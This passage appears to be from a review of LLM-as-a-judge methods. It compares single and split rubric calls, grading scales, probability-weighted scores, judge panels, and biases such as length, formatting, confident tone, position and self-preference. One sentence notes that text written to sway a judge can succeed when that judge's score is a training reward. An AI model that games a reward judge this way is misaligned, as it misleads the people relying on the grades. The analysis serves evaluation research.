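Comparison with a reference is a good default, but it doesn't suit every problem. *Mixture of Graders* tested 13 strategies on the same two benchmarks and found that comparison had the best average result, but in hindsight a different strategy was best on 76% of problems. That figure is weak evidence against the default, because if all 13 strategies were equally good and differed only by luck, another strategy would come first on 12 problems out of 13, or 92%. The researchers also trained a small model to choose a strategy after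 reading only the problem and the reference. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy, which is better evidence that some problems call for a different prompt. But training such a model requires many human grades.

### One call for all criteria, or one for each

A judge can grade a whole rubric in one call. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the prompt lists every item, and the judge must give a yes-or-no verdict on each, with the number of the step it concerns. Grading each criterion in a separate call lets the judge focus on that criterion, but it has to reread the trace every time.

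The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared a single call using the original rubric with four more complicated methods. The five judges included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions, and none was a reasoning model. They graded school essays, answers to specialised biology questions, logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, and replies to harmful requests. The error is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score, divided by the range of the scale. An error of 0.12 on the essays, which experts marked from 1 to 6, is therefore about 0.6 of a mark.

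The table gives the errors for GPT-4.1. "Split criteria" means a separate call for each item on the biology and DNA tasks, and a weighted tree of sub-criteria on the other two. For the last column, a program called DSPy searched for the prompt with the smallest error on model-written practice answers.

| Task | Original rubric, one call | Split criteria | Rubric rewritten by a model | Prompt optimised by DSPy |
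|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |

No alternative was clearly better than the single call on any task, and some were far worse. But some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts. On the DNA task, the optimised prompt gave an error of exactly 0.188 with four of the five judges. Different models rarely make errors of the same size, so the prompt probably led them to give nearly every log the same score. The comparison is therefore better evidence about these particular prompts than about optimisation in general.

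The report's headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error, measures the benefit of a better model, although the report attributes it to the single-rubric method. It compares the tested models with weaker judges that also used that method (GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA task, and Prometheus, an older open model fine-tuned for grading, on the harmful requests). Evidence for the simpler method has to come from comparisons within one model, like those in the table.

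Separate calls seemed to help weaker judges. On the biology questions, which had up to 22 items each, they reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.175 to 0.148. With only 48 answers, most such differences are within the margin of error, but a small model plausibly makes more mistakes when it has to score a long list in one call.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants graded the 48 biology answers. In the most conservative analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, but only the essay difference was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the human graders. With three people per task, this is weak evidence about non-experts in general, and it doesn't show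 whether the judge could replace an expert.

Extra stages can still help when they add new information. *RefGrader* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading proofs in one step, reliably flagged incorrect solutions but gave partial credit badly. It instead grades in several steps, first turning the reference solution into a rubric for that problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) likewise gave its judge a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combined several runs. The average error was 0.926 points on a 0–7 scale.

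### Choosing the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the students' and the models' average scores.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
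| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chat replies | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but the type of item mattered much more than the scale. There were only 25 items of each type, so the small differences within a row may be due to chance. Averaging the six models also makes them look better than they do individually. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's scores alone had a correlation of 0.816 with the students' scores, and Mistral 7B's had 0.596.

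Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so the study tests the range of numbers, not the number of levels. It also shows that a judge's scores can't simply be converted from one scale to another. On chat replies, Mistral's scores on the three scales had an intraclass correlation of only 0.479 after rescaling.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang et al., 2025) compared grading scales with three levels and two. Its benchmark has 2,593 expert-written criteria for reports by AI research agents. Three judges and nine human experts marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The judges' macro-F1 against the experts was between 0.53 and 0.57. When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", macro-F1 rose to between 0.72 and 0.76.

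Merging labels raises agreement without improving any judgment. Suppose a judge and an expert give the same verdict on 66 of 100 criteria, and 16 of their 34 disagreements are between "partially" and "not". Merging those two labels raises their agreement to 82. Macro-F1 also rises because there are fewer labels to confuse. If all labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three labels and 0.50 with two, a difference of 17 points, though the real labels were probably not so evenly spread.

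A two-level grade for a whole solution loses information, since it can give a solution with a single slip the same grade as a blank page. This loss did not change the ranking of the three research agents, but it can matter more when choosing among imperfect answers. Ma and colleagues (2026) used their 0–7 judge to pick the best of 16 proofs for each problem, and the chosen proofs had an average human grade of 4.14. A simple pass-or-fail judge's choices averaged 2.48, and perfect selection would have given 4.62. The pass-or-fail judge was a naive baseline, so the coarser scale may explain only part of the gap between the two judges.

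Sharma and colleagues also varied the wording of the criteria. Adding short examples raised macro-F1 by 1 to 4 points, while having a model expand the experts' text lowered it by 15 to 22 points.

### Using the probabilities behind a score

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, including each number on the scale. Suppose a judge grading two answers from 1 to 5 assigns these probabilities to the scores.

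| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.3 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3.5 |

The most probable score for both is 4, so an ordinary judge would usually report a tie. The expected score, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability, preserves the judge's preference for A. For A, it is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.3.

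Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use this method to reduce contradictions between a judge's scores and its pairwise choices. A contradiction occurs, for example, when the judge gives two answers the same score but prefers one of them in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* asks for a score out of 100, rescales the probabilities of the valid scores so that they add up to 1, and converts the expected score back to the original scale. (The printed formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves, which would flatten them and turn A's 4.3 into about 3.3. The accompanying text describes the usual calculation from the model's raw scores for each word.)

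With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, contradictions fell from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%. Most of the gain came from using probabilities, since G-Eval's older probability weighting had already lowered the rate to 15.77%. Some of the gain is an effect of the measure itself, because decimal scores rarely tie. Accuracy barely changed. On the five-point scale, the new score was closer to the correct one than the ordinary score in 51.8% of cases for Llama and 50.3% for GPT-4o.

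For pairwise grading, *TrustJudge* shows the judge the two answers in both orders and adds up each answer's probability of winning. Suppose A's probability is 0.60 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second, while B's probabilities in those same two orders are 0.30 and 0.45. The usual rule would record a tie because the winner changes with the order. Adding gives A 0.95 and B 0.75, so A wins. Again with Llama 3.1 70B, this reduced the share of five-answer groups with circular or otherwise inconsistent preferences from 15.22% to 4.40%.

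A judge trained to reason was less consistent. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 gave contradictory judgments on 58.75% of pairs, compared with 29.73% for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. This result comes from one small model, and larger reasoning models may behave differently.

The method needs access to the probabilities, which some providers don't supply. It may also help little if the judge reasons before scoring, because after writing reasoning that supports a 4, it may give almost all the probability to 4. Averaging several independent runs gives a similar estimate but is slower.

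### Temperature and repeated runs

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, the model always takes the most probable word, so repeated runs give nearly the same grade. Dev and colleagues used zero for this reason. They left out reasoning models partly because many of them can't be set to zero temperature.

Temperature seems to have little effect on the judge's agreement with people. Li and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, and Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with the students on the 0–5 scale stayed between 0.741 and 0.765. But a low temperature can hide uncertainty, because a judge with a 51% probability of passing a trace will pass it on every run at temperature zero.

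A single run can also mislead a researcher comparing judges. In Grayzel's first run of gpt-oss-120b, the model agreed with the human graders on 87.5% of 200 proofs, which made it look like the best judge in the study. Across four runs, its agreement ranged from about 83% to 88% and averaged 85.1%. Some of the variation may have come from the different companies that hosted the model.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) treats agreement between repeated grading runs as a sign of confidence and sends cases with low agreement to a person. This catches inconsistent grading but misses errors the judge repeats in every run.

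### Panels of judges

A panel combines the grades of different models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings more closely than one large judge did. Grayzel expected the same for proofs and chose three cheap models, one too generous and another too strict, so that a majority vote would balance their errors. The table shows how they did on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, 341 of which human graders passed. The table's counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

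| Judge or rule | Good proofs passed (of 341) | Bad proofs passed (of 659) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 325 | 183 | 80.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 303 | 120 | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 277 | 63 | 87.3% |
| Majority of the three | 311 | 107 | 86.3% |
| All three must pass | 265 | 45 | 87.9% |

The majority vote did not beat DeepSeek alone. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof gave the highest agreement with the human graders, but its lead over DeepSeek and the majority vote was within the margin of error and disappeared on proofs that Grayzel had set aside for checking. The difference in the kinds of error was robust. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority rejected 62 more bad proofs but also 46 more good ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile when a false pass is harmful, as when a proof goes into a training set. Even so, the human graders had failed about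 one in seven of the proofs that passed unanimously.

Grading 200 proofs cost $1.73 with the cheap panel and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7, and the two agreed with humans equally often on the first run. Opus was better at ranking proofs by quality. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the human grades, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

When judges give scores, a panel can average them, but the average depends on which models are on the panel. In *MathNet* (2026), four judges graded Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to 35 olympiad-level problems, and their scores ranged from 31.4% to 72.2%. The average was 46.0%, very close to the human expert's 46.8%, because Llama 4, by far the most lenient judge, happened to offset three strict ones. Without Llama 4, the average would have been 37.2%.

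Judges that give different scores may still rank systems similarly. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two judges' average scores for each system correlated at 0.95 or higher on all three measures, although one judge gave higher scores on some measures and lower scores on others. Changing the panel halfway through a study could therefore shift every score even if the ranking stayed the same. No rule for combining judges' scores removes an error that all the judges make.

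## Biases in judges that read reasoning

A judge is biased when a feature that should not matter changes its verdict. Suppose a judge fails the trace 4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 6, but reliably passes it once someone adds "clearly" to each step. The arithmetic is the same, so the confident tone must have changed the verdict. A judge that passes both versions because it overlooks the wrong product has made an error, but it hasn't shown a bias.

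Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, insist on distinguishing biases from plain mistakes because some earlier benchmarks counted both as biases. One example was preferring an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7. A reference solution can help a judge avoid that kind of mistake, but it may do nothing about a preference for confident prose.

### Changing one feature at a time

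Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to test judges for 12 biases. Seven concern an answer's style: its length, signs of authority such as citations, attractive formatting, confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional tone and needless specific detail. Two concern the text around the answers, such as a claim about what most people prefer. The other three concern the answer's position and its author's stated gender and race.

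The benchmark starts from pairs of answers that people have ranked. For the stylistic biases, a model removes the feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks that the better answer is still better, and the researchers discard pairs that fail the check. They score each judge by its bias sensitivity rate:

rate = correct verdicts that become wrong after the change / all verdicts that were correct before it

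The table gives this rate for some of the 18 judges. The last column is the overall loss of accuracy across all 12 biases, calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Length | Authority | Confident tone | Position | All 12 biases | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 7.9% | 11.8% | 4.9 |
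| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 25.4% | 12.4% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 28.2% | 35.3% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 21.5 |

The sensitivity rate overstates the bias of the stronger judges because it counts changes in only one direction. Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but it also changed 291 from wrong to right. If the added features had consistently made it favour the worse answer, it would have made few changes from wrong to right. Many of Claude's reversals were probably close calls. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and only 118 the other way, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

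These judges are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The differences between the columns are more useful because they show that a judge can be susceptible to one bias but not another. Citations hardly affected Kimi K2, but it reversed a quarter of its correct verdicts when the answers swapped positions.

### Position

Position bias in pairwise grading can favour either the first or the second answer. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. In one run, the model chose the first description 92% of the time, and in another, a different model chose the second 89% of the time. Order alone decided 40% of the items in the median run. The cause is not settled, but it can't simply be that the first answer makes a stronger impression.

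*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias, using five judges. It found almost no position bias, as the rates of choosing the first and second answers differed by at most 4 percentage points. But the two answers in each pair were identical. A judge can detect that and declare a tie, so the result is little evidence of how judges treat answers that differ but are close in quality. On real pairs, Norman and colleagues found substantial position bias in some judges.

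The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Soumik tested it on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table gives the change in agreement with human labels compared with a plain prompt, in percentage points, with MT-Bench first in each cell and LLMBar second. The combined method uses both orders, a five-part rubric and step-by-step reasoning.

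| Judge | Both orders | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 / −7.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 / −11.1 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 / −6.5 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |

Judging each pair in both orders, and calling a tie when the verdicts disagree, helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar. Human raters sometimes call a tie on MT-Bench, so some of the added ties are correct. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, and the rule discards correct verdicts. When one answer must be better, adding up the probabilities from both orders, as *TrustJudge* does, avoids forcing a tie. Grading each trace on its own removes order bias.

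Step-by-step reasoning never reduced agreement in these tests, though most of the gains were too small to be statistically significant. It is a reasonable default for comparing chat answers. The evidence is weaker for mathematics, where free-form reasoning often made judges' grades less consistent.

### Length and formatting

Longer answers often contain more of what the question asked for, so a judge that has learned to associate length with quality will usually be right. The association becomes a bias when the extra words add nothing. For example, restating the price three times before multiplying would lengthen the trace about Ann's pens without improving it.

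Soumik tested the effects of padding and completeness separately. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of these pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a complete answer cut off partway through. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of these pairs, so Claude was not just favoring brevity when it slightly preferred the shorter answers in the first set.

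No method Soumik tested reduced length bias in every judge. A blanket instruction to prefer short answers could also make a judge like Claude worse. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length on ordinary pairs of answers, which suggests the bias depends heavily on the material and the prompt.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of these judges. When the same content was presented as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type, four judges' preference for the formatted version was between +0.40 and +0.76, while GPT-4o's was only +0.10. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap is wide. Step-by-step reasoning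 reduced Claude's preference from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same format before judging them, which is easy to do with reasoning traces.

### Authority and confident tone

A citation is evidence only if the source exists and supports the claim. A judge that can't look up the source may treat the citation as a sign of care, because careful writers tend to cite sources. It may also treat a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, because people who know the answer hedge less. Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges pick up these associations in training and that fine-tuning a model for judging can strengthen them. For confident tone, their four fine-tuned judges had sensitivity rates from 26.3% to 68.4%, compared with 17.7% and 23.3% for two ordinary models of similar size.

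The effect of authority also depends on the subject. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had judges score answers from 1 to 10 with and without credibility cues. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, adding plausible citations hardly changed the scores. Unfavourable cues lowered them by 1.25 points on medical questions and 0.41 points on school arithmetic. A source's reputation may matter less in arithmetic because the judge can check the answer itself.

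Zhou and colleagues tried to train these biases out. They gave judges pairs in which the worse answer had one of the misleading features, and rewarded the judges for choosing the better answer. The overall sensitivity rate of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the misleading examples reduced it only to 20.7%, but gave slightly better results on four general tests of judging.

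The trained judge may have learned to penalize the misleading features instead of ignoring them. It was right on 77.4% of the pairs with misleading features, but on only 72.1% of the original pairs. A judge that ignored citations and tone should do about equally well on both. In the training data, the feature nearly always appeared in the worse answer, so marking down every citation would have earned rewards. Some of the difference may come from the check by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which removed ambiguous pairs after rewriting. Adding the feature to the better answer would show whether the judge then marks that answer as the loser.

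Text written to sway a judge can succeed, which is a particular concern when the judge's score is the reward in training.

### Own text, model text and familiar text

A judge may score its own answers highly because it is biased or because the answers are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these causes by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers, and counts only the excess as self-preference. According to Żatuchin's review of this work, rewriting both answers in the same style cut the excess by a third to a half, so much of it seems to come from style.

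A judge's excess preference for its own answers can be misleading, because judges are less certain about difficult questions and may wrongly favour any answer to them, including their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) estimated this effect from comparisons that didn't include the judge's own answer. In reproductions of four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

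Some self-preference remains even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could check. They looked only at requirements the output had failed and calculated this ratio:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

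A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On tests of computer code, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5's ratio was so high partly because it rarely made mistakes (97% of its verdicts were correct). On instructions such as avoiding commas, only two judges showed a statistically significant effect.

The ratio for code may not measure favouritism. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when it writes a program, it may misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the program, which is an error by Zhou and colleagues' definition. Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio was still 7 or more in all but the easiest group. But they measured difficulty by the 12 judges' average error rate, which can't rule out a blind spot particular to GPT-5. Such blind spots are especially relevant to reasoning, and they would also fit Tu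 and colleagues' finding that it made little difference whether a judge had written the trace itself, because the problem would be the shared mistake and not authorship.

Models may also prefer model-written text in general. In the experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed, each of five models chose between human descriptions of products, papers and films and descriptions by each of the same five models. The analysis splits the share of choices going to the model-written text into separate parts:

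share = average + appeal of the writer + general leaning of the chooser + own-model premium + noise

The own-model premium, the extra preference when the writer and the chooser are the same model, was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The preference that all the models shared was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely for these models. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product description is quite different from checking a proof. Żatuchin also discloses a business interest in the question, as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

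Familiarity could explain both preferences. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model can easily predict its words, as it usually can with its own output. Earlier work cited by Żatuchin found that judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it. Self-preference would then be one case of a preference for familiar text.

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on this. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related more to length and to a judge's ability to recognise its own output than to perplexity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed differences of style by having judges evaluate selections they had made. Judges seemed to favour their own selections, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judge. Labels had a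 clearer effect. Judges gave their own work an average score of 5.16 when it was labelled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labelled as someone else's.

Hiding the author's name is an easy precaution against self-preference. Using a judge from a different model family is another. Grading answers one at a time also helps, since Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without removing it. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself 4 to 5 points out of 100 too high relative to such a panel, enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

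### Grading real students

Judges that prefer model-written text may also be better at grading it. *RealMath-Eval* tests this with two sets of 224 solutions to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. High-school students wrote one set by hand, with 16 solutions per problem, and models of varying ability wrote the other while playing the part of a student. The researchers transcribed the students' solutions and removed those with serious transcription errors. Experts graded both sets in the same way.

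| Judge | Off by 2 points or more, students | Off by 2 points or more, models | Exact match, students | Exact match, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% | 37.9% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% | 37.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% | 33.9% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% | 25.9% | 37.4% |

Every judge did worse on the students' solutions than on the models'. Gemini's mean squared error was 2.96 for students and 1.24 for models, while DeepSeek's was high for both, at 7.57 and 7.12. When a second person graded 50 of the students' solutions, the two human grades matched exactly on 82% and never differed by two or more points, so an unclear marking scheme can't explain much of the judges' error.

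The researchers examined 64 student solutions on which Gemini was off by at least two points, and sorted the disagreements by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of errors | 26 | Gemini gave credit for work after a calculation error, but the rubric did not. |
| Logical rigour | 20 | Gemini overlooked a gap, such as a missing condition, that the human penalised. |
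| Norms of presentation | 18 | Skipped steps or unusual notation confused Gemini. |

The researchers also had a category for valuable insights the judge missed, but none of the 64 cases fell into it. The first two causes, which account for 46 cases, mostly made Gemini too generous. It tended to accept roughly correct work where the human grader applied the marking scheme strictly.

Several obvious remedies failed. Gemini's share of large errors rose from 28.7% to 33.9% when it was told to follow the student's line of thought before scoring, to 34.8% with an added verification stage, and to 31.2% with a vote among several instances. The best judges stayed below 40% exact agreement when given two graded examples from the same problem. The researchers rewrote 72 badly graded solutions in a standard style, and Gemini was still off by two points or more on 64 of them.

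Unfamiliar reasoning may be part of the cause. When a small language model predicted the next step in a faulty passage, the most predictable word in the step had an average probability of 0.11 if a student wrote it and 0.33 if a model did. The models' errors also clustered more tightly than the students'. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with rewriting having failed, since rewriting changes the wording and leaves the unusual reasoning in place.

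The gap between students and models does not strictly demonstrate a bias, because the two sets of solutions cover the same problems but differ in their errors as well as in who wrote them. The models' mistakes may have been easier to grade, and transcription may have made some students' work harder to follow. Whatever the cause, good results on model-written solutions don't show that a judge can mark a class's homework. The comparison used 14 problems and models that now have successors, so the size of the gap could well be different today.

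### Why a panel can look more reliable than it is

When nine judges all pass a trace, the strength of that evidence depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each judge passes a bad trace 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all nine will pass it about once in two million cases. If they always make the same errors, all nine will pass it 20% of the time, and eight of them add no information.

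Real panels fall between these extremes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single judge. For independent judges, it would be 1 / n. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors should have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online shopping, found a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge set-ups, making them equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. Adding more judges like these would not help much, because at that correlation the effective number cannot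 exceed 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8.

Choosing judges from different model families only partly reduces their shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. It also warns against counting every vote as a separate observation. If ten judges compare the same 100 pairs, a statistical test that uses a sample size of 1,000 instead of 100 will produce intervals that are too narrow.

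Models share some errors because some questions are hard for all of them. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* by estimating how often each of 18 models should fail at a given level of difficulty. Many pairs of models still failed together more often than expected, including some pairs from different companies. Judges were also more likely to wrongly accept answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. This correlation was about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions and 0.45 on mathematics, though one of the two measures was no longer statistically significant on mathematics when the researchers weighted easy questions differently.

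Kuai and colleagues then gave less weight to judges that shared errors with each other or with the model under review. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority vote to 88.2%. But weighting the judges only by their individual accuracy gave 88.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from giving the better judges more weight. A panel can still be worthwhile, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. But a panel's unanimity doesn't make its verdict nearly certain, and the share of bad traces that a unanimous panel passes has to be measured by comparing its verdicts with human grades.

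### What happens inside a biased judge

Most studies of bias change the input and record the new score. Xu and colleagues also examined the judges' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. They used 4,500 questions and seven kinds of cue, including stated authorship, length, tone and other reviewers' opinions. Unfavourable cues affected all seven judges more than favourable ones did, lowering the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points out of 10, compared with increases of 0.02 to 0.24 for favourable cues.

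In three open models, the cues shifted the activations in consistent directions that differed from one kind of cue to another. The researchers tested whether these directions affected the scores by adding one to the activations at a single layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × bias direction

Adding the direction for an unfavourable cue to the model's activations lowered the scores of answers without the cue. Subtracting it when an answer contained the cue brought the score back close to normal. A random change of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the directions can control the score, though Xu and colleagues point out that other mechanisms may also ordinarily contribute to the model's biased scores.

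The same directions can help identify unreliable grades. A simple classifier using them predicted which scores an unfavourable cue would lower, on three benchmarks it had not seen in training. Given one affected and one unaffected judgment, it identified the affected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. Someone running an open judge could use such a classifier to send suspect grades to a person. The classifier needs access to the judge's activations, which commercial providers rarely give, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on cues they had planted.

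## Rubrics, from general criteria to criteria written for one question

When a prompt asks only for a grade out of 10, the judge has no stated criteria for a good answer, and length, formatting or a confident tone can influence the grade. A rubric provides some of that guidance by listing what to look for, and it provides more when its criteria closely fit the question.

### Three kinds of criteria

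General criteria, such as clarity, apply to any answer, while others apply to one type of question. The judge in *BenGER*, for example, scores every German case solution on the same ten points of German marking practice. An instance-specific rubric applies to a single question, so someone has to write a new one for each question.

| Criterion for | How much change does Ann get? | Should the hospital disclose a harmless error? |
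|---|---|---|
| Any question | The reasoning is correct. | The argument is clear and well supported. |
| This type of question | The answer works out the total cost before the change. | The answer considers everyone the decision affects. |
| This question only | The answer states that the four pens cost $12. | The answer considers that the patient may want to know even though no harm followed. |

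The judge has to do the arithmetic to apply the general criterion to Ann's change, but it only has to find the 12 to apply the criterion in the last row. An instance-specific rubric therefore partly serves as a reference answer, because it gives the judge information it might not have.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, also distinguishes holistic from analytic rubrics. A holistic rubric produces one score for several criteria together, while an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately, so researchers can measure agreement on each one and find the unreliable criteria.

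General criteria take little effort to write and allow comparisons across questions. Rubrics written for one question can take much more. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a Chinese benchmark in which experts spent about three hours on each task, including its rubric.

### How experts write a rubric

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions in law and finance and 19,356 rubric items, with 10 to 30 per question. Each item should be atomic, meaning it checks only one thing, and objective enough for most readers to give the same yes or no. It should also contain everything the judge needs. An item about a bank's liquidity ratio, for example, states the formula the answer has to give. Items shouldn't overlap, or an answer could lose points twice for one mistake, but together they should cover everything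 in a perfect answer.

The expert first assigns each item one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole-number weight within that level. Weights run from +10 to −10, excluding zero. Items with negative weights describe faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

Even experts don't always follow these rules. One published item, worth 10 points, requires an answer to list all four steps a bank should take after early signs of a cash shortage. The item isn't really atomic, because an answer with three of the steps gets the same zero as an answer with none.

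A second expert reviews and edits each rubric, and an automated check looks for breaches of the rules. Finally, an independent expert marks each item "agree" or "disagree". These experts agreed with 93.9% of the items. They checked whether the listed items were accurate and relevant, which doesn't show whether the author left anything out.

Nagl recommends giving credit for reasoning instead of results alone, and finalizing the rubric before grading starts. If an examiner later finds a fault in the rubric, every answer already graded needs regrading with the revised criteria.

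### Turning the items into a score

HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations, and PRBench both use this score:

score = (weights of the positive items met + weights of the negative items triggered) / sum of all positive weights

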